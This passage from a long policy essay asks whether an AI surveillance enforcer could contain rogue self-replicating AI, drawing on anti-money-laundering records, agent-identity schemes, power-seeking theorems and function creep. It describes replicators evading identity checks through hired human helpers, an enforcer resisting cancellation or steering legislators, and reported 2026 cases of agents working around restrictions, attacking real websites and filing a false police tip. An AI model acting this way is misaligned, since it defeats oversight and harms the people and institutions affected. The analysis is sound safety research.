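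Banks look for criminal money in three main ways. They check a customer's identity when an account opens, a duty known as "know your customer". They use software to screen payments against lists of people under sanctions and patterns that suggest crime. If something looks wrong, they file a suspicious-activity report with a government office (in the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN). American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whether or not they suspect anything.

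Screening payments by amount or pattern would rarely catch a replicator, because the monthly bill for one copy looks like that of a small software company. Identity checks are a more serious obstacle, because a replicator has no passport and would have to forge, steal or borrow an identity.

An AI agent can use cryptocurrency without a bank, because anyone who can store a cryptographic key can hold a wallet without asking a company to open an account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires exchanges and similar businesses to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with each transfer. According to FATF's *Virtual Assets* (2026), 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its survey had passed laws for this "travel rule", up from 85 of 117 a year earlier, but 55 of those 91 had not yet issued a finding or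 taken any action against a business under the rule.

The rule doesn't cover transfers between two wallets that people hold themselves, because no regulated business takes part. These transfers are often visible on a public ledger, but it shows addresses, not names. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can often freeze the coins in a wallet. FATF reports that one issuer froze more than $29 million belonging to a Cambodian financial group that had laundered money for scam centres. The group then launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing.

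A replicator can therefore shelter its money in a self-held wallet, but to keep running it has to spend that money with someone who owns chips. If cloud companies refused payments from unidentified wallets, the replicator would gain little from holding one, and nobody would need to watch the millions of other people who use them. The weak points would be small providers that didn't check who was paying and resellers who rented from a large provider under their own names.

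### Identifying AI agents

Lawful AI agents have begun to shop and pay on people's behalf, which complicates the search for unlawful ones. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, that identity checks are designed for payments that a human explicitly approves. Fraud detectors are also trained on human behavior and become ineffective when software starts the transaction.

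One response is to identify the agent as well as the customer. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that an executive at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, described this as the financial industry's next compliance challenge. Several schemes exist or are being developed. Mastercard's ties each agent to a cardholder, and Visa's lets shops check an agent's cryptographic signature, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that runs a worldwide system of identity codes for companies, proposes credentials with which an agent could prove who it acts for and what it is allowed to do.

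Regulators were still working out their requirements at the end of 2026. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that they consider verifiable identities for financial agents, linked to legal entities, but do not recommend a particular policy. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was planning a framework to cover agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The regulator's November guidance told firms to work out how they would know that they were dealing with an agent. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the guidance also asked them to consider whether to accept payments from a wallet that an agent controls.

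These schemes are meant for agents that answer to someone. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, states that an AI agent always needs a human to deploy it and that this person remains legally responsible. A rogue replicator is by definition an exception, so if every cloud company required a credential naming a responsible person, it could not honestly obtain one.

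A replicator could steal a credential, though. If it took over a company's server, it might find a purchasing agent there with a valid credential and permission to spend. Spending limits would contain the damage, but even $50 a day would pay for one chip around the clock at the prices Air and colleagues give.

A rogue agent could also claim to be human. A cloud company that turned away unidentified agents would have to tell them apart from unidentified people, and the surest way to do that is to make every customer prove who they are. A rule meant for agents would then apply to everyone. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes agent identity as part of a deeper conflict between the internet's privacy norms and the banking system's demand for identification. How much privacy people lose depends on where the rule applies. Having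 to show identification to rent an advanced chip is a modest burden, but having to show it to buy a newspaper article would end most anonymous reading.

### The record of anti-money-laundering controls

Governments have already tried something close to universal financial monitoring. The American system began with a 1970 law, and most countries now have a similar one. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in one year. About 335,000 institutions and other filers submit these reports, and officials searched the data more than 63.9 million times.

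In the best-known assessment, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Pol concluded that anti-money-laundering controls have less than a 0.1 per cent impact on criminal finances. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes, he estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for each dollar intercepted. A 2011 United Nations estimate, which interest.co.nz cites, put the controls' success rate at 0.2 per cent.

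Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive. Nobody really knows how much criminals earn. The percentage also measures money rather than people, so it doesn't show what share of launderers the police catch. Police can catch a launderer and recover nothing. Controls that recovered nothing could still be worthwhile if they deterred enough crime.

Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter looked for that deterrent effect in a 2025 review of the evidence, which Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarises. They found no evidence that money laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, and put the worldwide cost of the controls in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Their finding is stronger evidence against the controls than Pol's percentage because it doesn't depend on a guess about total criminal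 income. Judge and Kashyap, in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), also thought the American system seemed far from effective, but stressed that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

Nazzari and Reuter did find that the reports help police build cases, and official figures suggest how. In fiscal 2025, the US tax service's criminal division opened only 11.7 per cent of its investigations because of a bank's report or a similar filing, but in 88.6 per cent of them the main suspect was the subject of at least one such filing. The second figure somewhat overstates the system's usefulness, since a filing can exist without being useful, and with more than 20 million cash reports a year, many people who handle cash will be in the database. Still, the gap suggests that the records are much better for learning about a suspect than for finding one, and the case for prevention depends on finding suspects.

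FinCEN also reports figures for a more successful programme, in which it asks its foreign counterparts to stop funds after people or companies report that a fraudster has tricked them into sending money abroad. Victims reported about $363 million through this programme in fiscal 2025, and the counterparts froze half of it. The 392 referrals were selected cases, so we can infer little from the rate about fraud in general. But the result is evidence that a late response can work if somebody notices quickly and the authorities have arranged beforehand whom to call. The programme depends on banks knowing who holds each account, but not on anyone having predicted the fraud.

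Supporters of an AI enforcer could reply that nobody has tried universal monitoring. The United States left lawyers and estate agents out of important parts of its anti-money-laundering system. Banks must report customers who may be very profitable to them, and almost every large bank in the United States and western Europe has paid fines for violations, many involving the board of directors. An AI enforcer that read every payment itself would not lose fees by reporting a customer, and it would not get tired.

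That reply is correct but incomplete. The monitoring that governments have built has cost hundreds of billions of dollars and doesn't stop people who adapt to it, but this doesn't prove that complete monitoring would fail too. However, the gaps exist because influential professions and companies resisted or ignored the rules. They would have the same reasons to resist an AI enforcer, which would need the same legislatures to give it access. Anyone who argues that universal monitoring would work has to explain how it would become universal, when more than fifty years of effort and very large fines have not made financial monitoring universal.

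Payment monitoring could cover fewer businesses for replicators than for money launderers, but it could also miss some replicators entirely. A launderer can put money into houses, restaurants or racehorses, so almost any business may need watching. A replicator that pays for machines must buy from the much smaller number of companies that rent out suitable chips. But a replicator on hijacked machines may never make a payment, whereas criminals can't avoid money altogether.

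Suppose each copy would make 10 more, 5 on rented machines and 5 on hijacked ones. Perfect payment screening would stop the rentals and leave 5. By the coverage formula, the enforcer would then need to cover 80 per cent of the remaining machines, instead of 90 per cent, to stop growth. That is a real gain, but it would shrink if the replicator shifted its effort from renting to break-ins. Under the no-escape standard, screening adds almost nothing, because a single copy that never pays for anything is enough to make the enforcer fail.

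### From machines to people

A replicator that couldn't pass an identity check might find someone to pass it, as criminals already do. FATF describes a fraud network, broken up by Spanish police in 2025, that allegedly laundered about €460 million from more than 5,000 victims, partly through exchange accounts in different people's names. In other cases, attackers used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews to pose as recruiters, then tricked applicants into installing malware. Humans ran these schemes, but a capable AI system could write the messages and hold the interviews.

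Suppose a rogue AI poses as a start-up and hires a freelance bookkeeper by email. She doesn't know that her employer is a program. It asks her to open a cloud account in her own name and reimburses her each month with a little extra. Her passport is real, her card works, and the chips are where the register says they are. If the cloud company requires a credential for the agent using the account, the credential truthfully names her.

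The machines on this account would look like any other small customer's. To find the replicator, an enforcer would have to find out who hired the woman who opened the account, how they paid her and whom else they had hired, which means reading her messages and examining her income. Some helpers would know more than she does, and might help for money or out of sympathy for an AI system that asked them to save it from deletion. To catch helpers in advance, an enforcer would have to treat opening an account, or taking work from a stranger, as a warning sign. Millions of people do these things every week, so the enforcer would face the same false-alarm problem as with workloads, but would be flagging people instead.

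Governments could instead make cloud companies liable for what their customers run, and leave the checking to them. Nazzari and Reuter describe how financial institutions under similar pressure have cut ties with whole countries to reduce their own risk, and how South Sudan has had trouble obtaining international finance as a result. A cloud company that faced a large fine for hosting a replicator might turn away freelancers, customers from poor countries and anyone without a long credit history. These customers would lose access to advanced computing even if no one read their files.

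Relying on human helpers would also slow a replicator down. If each new copy needed a new recruit who took a week to find and persuade, the population would double weekly at best, and a ten-day delay would leave fewer than three copies for each one that escaped. A single recruit could speed this up by renting many chips, but the bill would be large enough for the cloud company to ask about. Helpers can also become suspicious and report what they have seen. The slower spread gives investigators time to start from one odd account and follow it with a warrant. The case for monitoring everyone in advance is therefore weakest for outbreaks that rely on human helpers, where monitoring would intrude most on people's lives.

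## How an enforcer's own planning can widen its mandate

A government might decide that catching a few more replicators doesn't justify reading a freelance bookkeeper's messages. The sixth step of the surveillance argument predicts that an AI enforcer able to plan would still seek access to them, because that would help it do its job. It would do this even if it had no desire for power.

### How a harmless goal can lead to a search for power

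In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its makers explicitly counteracted them. In a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more games. More computers would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. He also expected such a system to treat barriers as problems to solve. If its makers gave it a revulsion against rewriting its own code, it might build another agent to do the rewriting.

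Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some intermediate goals make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to file their tax returns, for example, but they file to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

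A modest goal doesn't necessarily help. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specification. Each test is worth less than the one before, but if testing has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

The enforcer's goal is even harder to finish, because paperclips stay made, whereas a new replicator could appear the day after a perfect search. The enforcer also can't confirm that no replicators exist now. Suppose it believes there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden outbreak, and each search would find an existing outbreak nine times out of ten. After one clean search, the chance falls to about 1.1 per cent, and after a second, if the searches' errors are independent, to about 0.1 per cent. But if half of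 the original 10 per cent was the chance of an outbreak on machines the enforcer can't search, the total will stay above 5 per cent however often it searches the others. To get below that, the enforcer would need access to more machines.

Bostrom's most extreme conclusions concern a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and can acquire new resources very easily. He notes that seeking more resources may often not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily get or use them. An enforcer with a fixed budget, whose staff refuse most of its requests, is in roughly that position.

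### Six ways the mandate could grow

An enforcer that has orders to prevent outbreaks and can read the records of three large cloud companies might first ask for the records of smaller companies. Bostrom notes that extra information never has negative value in standard models of decision-making, though he warns that these models leave out a good deal. The enforcer therefore needs little more reason to make this request than a belief that the records are easy to obtain.

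Next, the enforcer might seek login access to the machines. A warning to an infected server's owner can arrive too late, and the enforcer could save hours by stopping the program itself. This step also assumes that owners won't act quickly enough and that the enforcer's interventions will do less damage than the delay.

Acting on precursors, such as a student's purchase of chip time, requires a much bigger assumption, either that precursors predict outbreaks well or that the enforcer cares little about the innocent people it stops. Almost no precursors lead to an outbreak, so an enforcer that acted on them would probably care little about those people.

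The enforcer might then restrict systems it can't inspect. A hospital might encrypt its servers' memory and show no sign of hosting a replicator. But after many searches elsewhere have found nothing, most of the enforcer's remaining doubt is about places like the hospital. If it restricts the hospital's servers because of that doubt, it is assuming that owners have to prove their machines safe.

The fifth extension is to protect the monitoring from removal. Suppose the legislature considers ending the programme and the enforcer expects more outbreaks without it. Cancellation would then work against the enforcer's goal, but the enforcer would resist only if it cared about outbreaks after its mandate ended and treated the legislature's decision as an obstacle rather than an instruction.

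Finally, the enforcer might try to influence the rules that limit it. It could do this without lying, for instance by putting the most frightening cases first in the threat assessments that legislators read. This assumes that it plans over months, understands politics fairly well, and is willing to steer the people who supervise it. In case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change and coached a human who was acting on their behalf. An agent in such a case might be trying to protect another model or steer a human coworker. These cases make the last two extensions less speculative, although none of them amounts to lobbying a legislature.

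If, for illustration, each of the six assumptions were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the enforcer would have about a 41 per cent chance of making the first four extensions and about a 26 per cent chance of making all six. The first four deserve separate attention because an obedient enforcer could make them all by asking permission and getting it, much as human agencies have acquired new powers. The last two require an enforcer that works against the people it answers to.

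### Theorems about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved part of the general claim for a simple kind of agent. It moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the plan that earns the most. A reward function is a rule that assigns a reward to every state. The power of a state s is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

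power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of nine can expect 9/10. If an enforcer could either shut down or continue to any of those nine states, shutdown would be best for only one in ten random reward functions.

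The theorems don't depend on rewards being chosen at random. If any reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could settle makes staying on better. When staying on gives the agent more states to settle in than shutting down does, most rearrangements of the rewards therefore favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Their proofs cover perfect planners that can fully observe a finite world, and the researchers acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later extended the results to imperfect planners, including agents that accept any plan that is good enough.

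Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can't infer from these results what AI systems will do. An agent might not pursue something even if it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

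Thorstad doubts that counting reward functions reveals much, since an agent acts on the rewards it has and not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, many more rearrangements would favour crime, but he would not be much more likely to commit one. He thinks the same may hold for an AI system that has learned human values reasonably well.

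Thorstad's "Dreamland" example replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the counting argument implies that most agents will choose to enter it, which would make the danger easy to fix. But a sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland is hardly different from shutdown, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that results about avoiding shutdown help explain how a harmful agent would protect itself, but not why it would have harmful aims.

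*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a precise version of the claim that power is useful for many goals, but it does not defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

Thorstad's objections are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts, but they matter less for an enforcer than for AI systems in general. An enforcer's makers will have chosen prevention as its goal, and wider access plainly helps with that, so there is no need to average over all the goals it might have. Thorstad is also arguing against the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. An enforcer that read a million people's messages without permission would fall far short of that, but it would still confirm the sixth step. His bank example still applies, because whether an enforcer takes the access depends on what else it values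 and how much.

### When another extension stops being worthwhile

An enforcer that weighs costs against benefits will stop extending surveillance at some point. Suppose the risk of an outbreak is 1 per cent a year, and each extension of surveillance halves the remaining risk at a cost of 1 unit a year. If an outbreak would cost 1,000 units, the expected loss without surveillance is 10 units a year. The first extension saves 5 units a year, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The fourth would save only 0.625, less than it costs, so the enforcer stops after three.

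In general, if p is the yearly risk at the start, L the cost of an outbreak and c the yearly cost of an extension, the nth extension is worthwhile as long as

pL/2^n > c.

If an outbreak would cause 1,000,000 units of harm, the enforcer stops after 13 extensions. If it counts no harm from the extensions themselves, it never stops, for the same reason Bostrom's agent never stops checking its paperclips.

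The cost of 1 unit might cover only staff and machines. The table shows what happens if the enforcer also counts lost liberty, either as a fixed 3 units per extension or as an amount that grows as each extension reaches into something more private.

| Yearly cost that the enforcer counts for each extension | Extensions if an outbreak costs 1,000 | Extensions if an outbreak costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
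| 1 unit | 3 | 13 |
| 4 units, including 3 for lost liberty | 1 | 11 |
| 1 unit for the first, doubling each time | 2 | 7 |
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

A fixed penalty for lost liberty makes a large difference only when the stakes are low. In the million-unit case, the penalty would have to exceed 625 units per extension to stop the enforcer after three. Multiplying the assumed stakes by a thousand adds about ten extensions. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between the two figures for the stakes, and an enforcer that made its own estimate would in effect set its own mandate.

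Surveillance can also create dangers as large as the one it prevents, for example if a replicator or a would-be dictator takes over the monitoring system. Suppose each extension adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of such a takeover, and a takeover would do as much damage as an outbreak. In the million-unit case, this adds 10 units to the expected harm from each extension, and the enforcer stops after nine. It would stop there even if an outbreak did a billion times more damage, because the damage from a takeover would grow by the same factor. An enforcer that counted only the damage from rogue replicators would overlook this limit.

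### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed giving an AI system most of these powers from the start. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argued that technology was making mass destruction cheaper and easier, that nobody could stop its advance, and that people would increasingly fail to monitor it. He also thought a limited guardian would be much easier to build than an AI system that could be trusted to transform the world for the better. The guardian would keep the world stable while people worked out how to build the more ambitious system.

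His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to powerful worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world, and control a massive number of robots. It would also be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run people's homes. Besides keeping dangerous technology in check, it would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

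Several of the enforcer's built-in goals are meant to limit it. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or taking any action whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals, and it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. But it would also have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, which makes protecting its own position part of its mandate. Such technologies might include a tool for hiding from its surveillance or a reliable way to switch it off.

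The rule about majorities would limit this power only to the extent that the Nanny could correctly judge what people would think of plans they hadn't heard about. Goertzel admitted he had no perfect answer to the danger of misinterpreted goals. He also granted that setting up a Nanny would require either unusual cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission.

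Goertzel responded to the objection that any AI system would seek power by saying that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to systems competing with rivals of similar strength. A Nanny would have no such rivals, and he saw no reason for it to become selfish. His response answers the worry that power corrupts, but only part of Omohundro's argument. The chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it is the only robot in the world. A Nanny whose goal was to keep the planet safe for 200 years would have the same reason, unless its other goals outweighed that reason.

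The time limit is also less settled than it looks. The 2011 essay assumes that a permanent or very long constraint on technology would be undesirable, but the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), describes a Nanny that might either delay the arrival of dramatically superhuman AI or prevent it forever.

*Nanny AI*, a short online entry on the proposal, mentions an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a much more powerful AI safe. If so, the plan loses its main advantage, which was that people could build the Nanny first.

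### The nightwatchman

A newer proposal aims to keep the enforcer's mandate as small as possible. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is about settling other star systems, not policing computers on Earth. If one settlement conquered an occupied galaxy, nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, so Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and to prevent violations instead of punishing them. Every probe that left the solar system would therefore carry a superintelligent AI enforcer. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

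The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code that required settlers to respect property rights and forbade them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise, settlers could mostly govern themselves as they liked.

Even this short code would require a great deal of power. The nightwatchman would keep a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that nobody in the settlement could successfully challenge it. It might have to monitor industrial growth, plausibly including every large facility, and would probably need to audit how people used computing power. It would ensure that any new superintelligent AI was either aligned with it or unable to interfere with it. It would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard, and would have to detect attempts to disable its monitoring.

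These powers closely match those an enforcer might seek through its own planning, including protecting the monitoring from removal. Forethought arrived at them by working out what the job required, which suggests that an enforcer could want such powers even if nothing were wrong with its motives. Forethought leaves changes to the code to legitimate authorities, who would send updates to every nightwatchman.

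But the nightwatchman's job is extreme. Forethought considers the possibility that a single reckless settlement could destroy everything within its reach. With billions of galaxies, even a very rare failure becomes almost certain, so the nightwatchman has to meet the no-escape standard with complete reliability. On Earth, by contrast, a warning can cross the planet in a fraction of a second, and many replicators would do far less damage. Forethought would also accept laxer monitoring for lesser offences, such as avoiding galactic taxes.

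Forethought also notes that if all nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every settlement, but varied designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. A bad code could also become permanent. As a partial remedy, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but this would leave nobody to prevent suffering within each galaxy.

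Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It hopes that provably secure AI and structured transparency could eventually provide those guarantees, but says we shouldn't trust any current government with such power. Nobody can give such guarantees for an AI enforcer today, so the proposal offers little support for building one now.

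### Bounded goals, limited authority and fixed prohibitions

An enforcer's makers could avoid giving it open-ended goals. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests short time horizons, goals that take few resources to fulfil and an aversion to risk as ways to make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. For example, an enforcer might have to check a given list of machines by midnight, report any that look infected and stop, rather than prevent all replication. Any access it gained after that would not help it complete the task.

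The deadline matters as much as the list of machines. Without a deadline, an enforcer told to become as certain as possible that the listed machines were clean could keep checking indefinitely, like the agent with 32 paperclips. Asking for 95 per cent confidence instead of the most it could achieve would also help. But a bounded goal doesn't restrict the enforcer's methods. If breaking into a neighbouring network were one way to reach 95 per cent by midnight, an agent that accepted any adequate plan might choose it, which is why Turner and Tadepalli's extension to such agents matters.

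Limited authority would restrict the means an enforcer can choose. The enforcer would use only the permissions people had given it, ask when it needed more, and accept a refusal. Its makers could train it to respect these limits or build them into systems it doesn't control. Training alone is weaker protection if Omohundro is right that capable systems treat barriers as problems to solve.

In the stopping-point example, a high enough estimate of the damage from an outbreak can override any fixed weight placed on liberty, but it can't override an absolute ban, such as one on reading private messages without a warrant. Such a ban is hard to word, because an enforcer forbidden to read messages might ask the messaging company's own AI to summarise them, just as Omohundro's system built another agent to get around its revulsion. And if a government adds an exception for catastrophic threats, the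 enforcer's estimate of the threat again determines how far it can go.

All three limits would let some replicators escape. An enforcer that respected them could aim for containment, but it would have to admit that it could not meet the no-escape standard.

### How current agents treat restrictions

These replies depend on whether AI agents respect limits in practice, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. It comes from hacking tests and from agents doing ordinary work, because no one has yet tested an AI enforcer with a government mandate.

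The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic hacking tests in which models were wrongly told they were in a simulation without internet access. In these tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models lacked the released versions' cyber safeguards.

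The false prompt explains much of this, but probably not all. In a September assessment, Anthropic described editing a transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. When Thorstad asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. The Mythos 5 result is a reason not to rely too heavily on such answers, because a model can recognise a possible harm and go ahead anyway.

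Anthropic also found that the models never went beyond trying to solve their exercises. Some tried to stop, and none coordinated with other agents or hid evidence. That is fairly good evidence against a general tendency to seek power. It is less reassuring about an enforcer, whose assigned task would be to prevent outbreaks everywhere, because a model can stay within a task that broad and still access a great many computers.

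Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, is more directly relevant to limited authority. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

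"Most cases" here means most of the incidents that Anthropic found, not most of Claude's work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of test results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses. That rate might be tolerable in an office assistant, but an enforcer that took 10 million actions a day could make up to 1,000 such attempts a day, and monitoring might miss others.

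Limits outside the model's control seem to have held better in at least one review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* examined recent tests run in the company's sandbox, a sealed environment for trying out models, and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did exploit configuration mistakes, but they compromised nothing outside the sandbox. Anthropic also introduced a classifier that detects aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

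An enforcer couldn't work in a sealed sandbox, because its job would be on real networks. It could still be required to get a person's approval for each new kind of access, through a system it could not alter. At Palisade's pace of one doubling every 54 minutes, the number of copies would grow by about half during a 30-minute wait for approval. If the enforcer made 1,000 requests a day and each took half an hour to review, reviewing them would take about 63 full-time staff. That is a small expense for a government, though the reviewers would need enough independent information to recognise a bad request.

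## How surveillance powers have spread, and the risk of making them permanent

Requiring a person to approve each new kind of access can stop an AI enforcer from widening its own mandate, but people can still widen it. A legislature might pay for a system that finds rogue replicators and, a few years later, let the tax office search its data. This could happen even if the AI always followed its operators' instructions. The best evidence on how likely this is comes from powers governments have given human agencies.

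### What function creep means

Hundreds of publications a year use the phrase "function creep", but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found no paper about the concept itself. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". For example, a city might install cameras that read number plates to charge tolls. The police ask for help finding a stolen car, then for a list of every car near a burglary, and eventually for every car near a protest. Each request uses the same cameras and seems a small addition to the last, but the toll system ends up recording who attends protests, which few residents would have accepted at the start.

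Openly expanding a system falls outside this definition. If a parliament debates a new use and votes for it, the decision may be unwise, but people have had a chance to notice it. Publicity can therefore help against gradual change by exposing it, but it does little against a majority that wants more surveillance.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. An AI enforcer would be an extreme example. A model that searches computer logs for replicators could search the same logs for pirated films if somebody changed a sentence of its instructions. But a system won't necessarily be used for every job it can do. In the cases below, much depended on who could demand a new use, who would find out about it, and who could refuse.

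### American telephone records

In late 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk on the president's authority. The records contained the numbers on each call, its date and its length, but not what anyone said. Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, described the programme's later history to Congress. He chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent executive-branch agency that had investigated the programme.

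In 2006, the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, agreed that this covered nearly all the call records of certain phone companies. The companies had to supply new records every day, before any particular investigation needed them. The board concluded that the law didn't authorise this, because such a broad reading would put no limits on what counted as "relevant".

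The court's own work had changed in a similar way. A 1978 law created it to consider warrants for particular people, places or accounts. From 2004, it also approved whole programmes of bulk collection after hearing only from government lawyers. Former judges told the board that they had been comfortable hearing only from the government on individual warrants, but would have made much better decisions about new programmes if they had heard opposing views.

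Before the NSA could search the records for a phone number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then see that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of those. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would lead to about a million other numbers. The board recommended stopping one step earlier, which would have reduced the total to about 10,000.

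From 2012, the court also let the NSA run these searches automatically and put the results in a separate store. The board wanted to require analysts to show reasonable suspicion before searching that store, too.

The board found that the programme had shown minimal value. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records were most useful for learning more about people whom investigators already suspected, as bank reports are in money-laundering cases, and even then they largely duplicated the FBI's work. Two of the board's five members disagreed with two of its twelve recommendations and some of its analysis.

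However, the board saw no sign that anyone was using the records to harass or blackmail people, or for anything except counterterrorism. The NSA had broken the court's rules, but mostly by accident, because the programme was so large and complicated. Medine warned that collecting so much created a risk of "mission creep", but he did not say it had already happened. The case is strong evidence that a narrow law can come to support nearly universal collection, but little evidence that such a collection soon becomes a tool of repression.

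Section 215 had an expiry date, which Congress twice postponed while the programme was running. Most voters could not have objected, because they didn't know the programme existed. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it to the press in June 2013. When the law was next due to expire, in 2015, Congress ended bulk collection. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to particular suspects.

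This narrower programme cost over $100 million in three years, according to PCLOB, and the NSA stopped using it after repeatedly running into errors in the data. Ending bulk collection had taken more than thirteen years, and it might have taken much longer without the leak.

### British councils

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 sets rules for covert surveillance, and local councils were among the bodies that could use it. The Independent reported that officials in Poole had authorised two weeks of surveillance of a family they wrongly accused of lying about their address to get a place at a popular primary school. The council had also used the Act to spy on fishermen. The newspaper said the law was originally intended to protect national security and investigate serious crime.

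The campaign group Big Brother Watch found other examples. Some appear in *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, a 2015 review of British surveillance from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. More than a dozen authorities had spied on dog owners to see whose animals were fouling the streets. Five had used the Act against people suspected of breaking the indoor smoking ban, and Suffolk County Council had used it for a test purchase of a puppy. Statewatch's *UK*, a short notice about the group's research, reports 8,575 surveillance operations by 372 councils in two years, or more than eleven a day.

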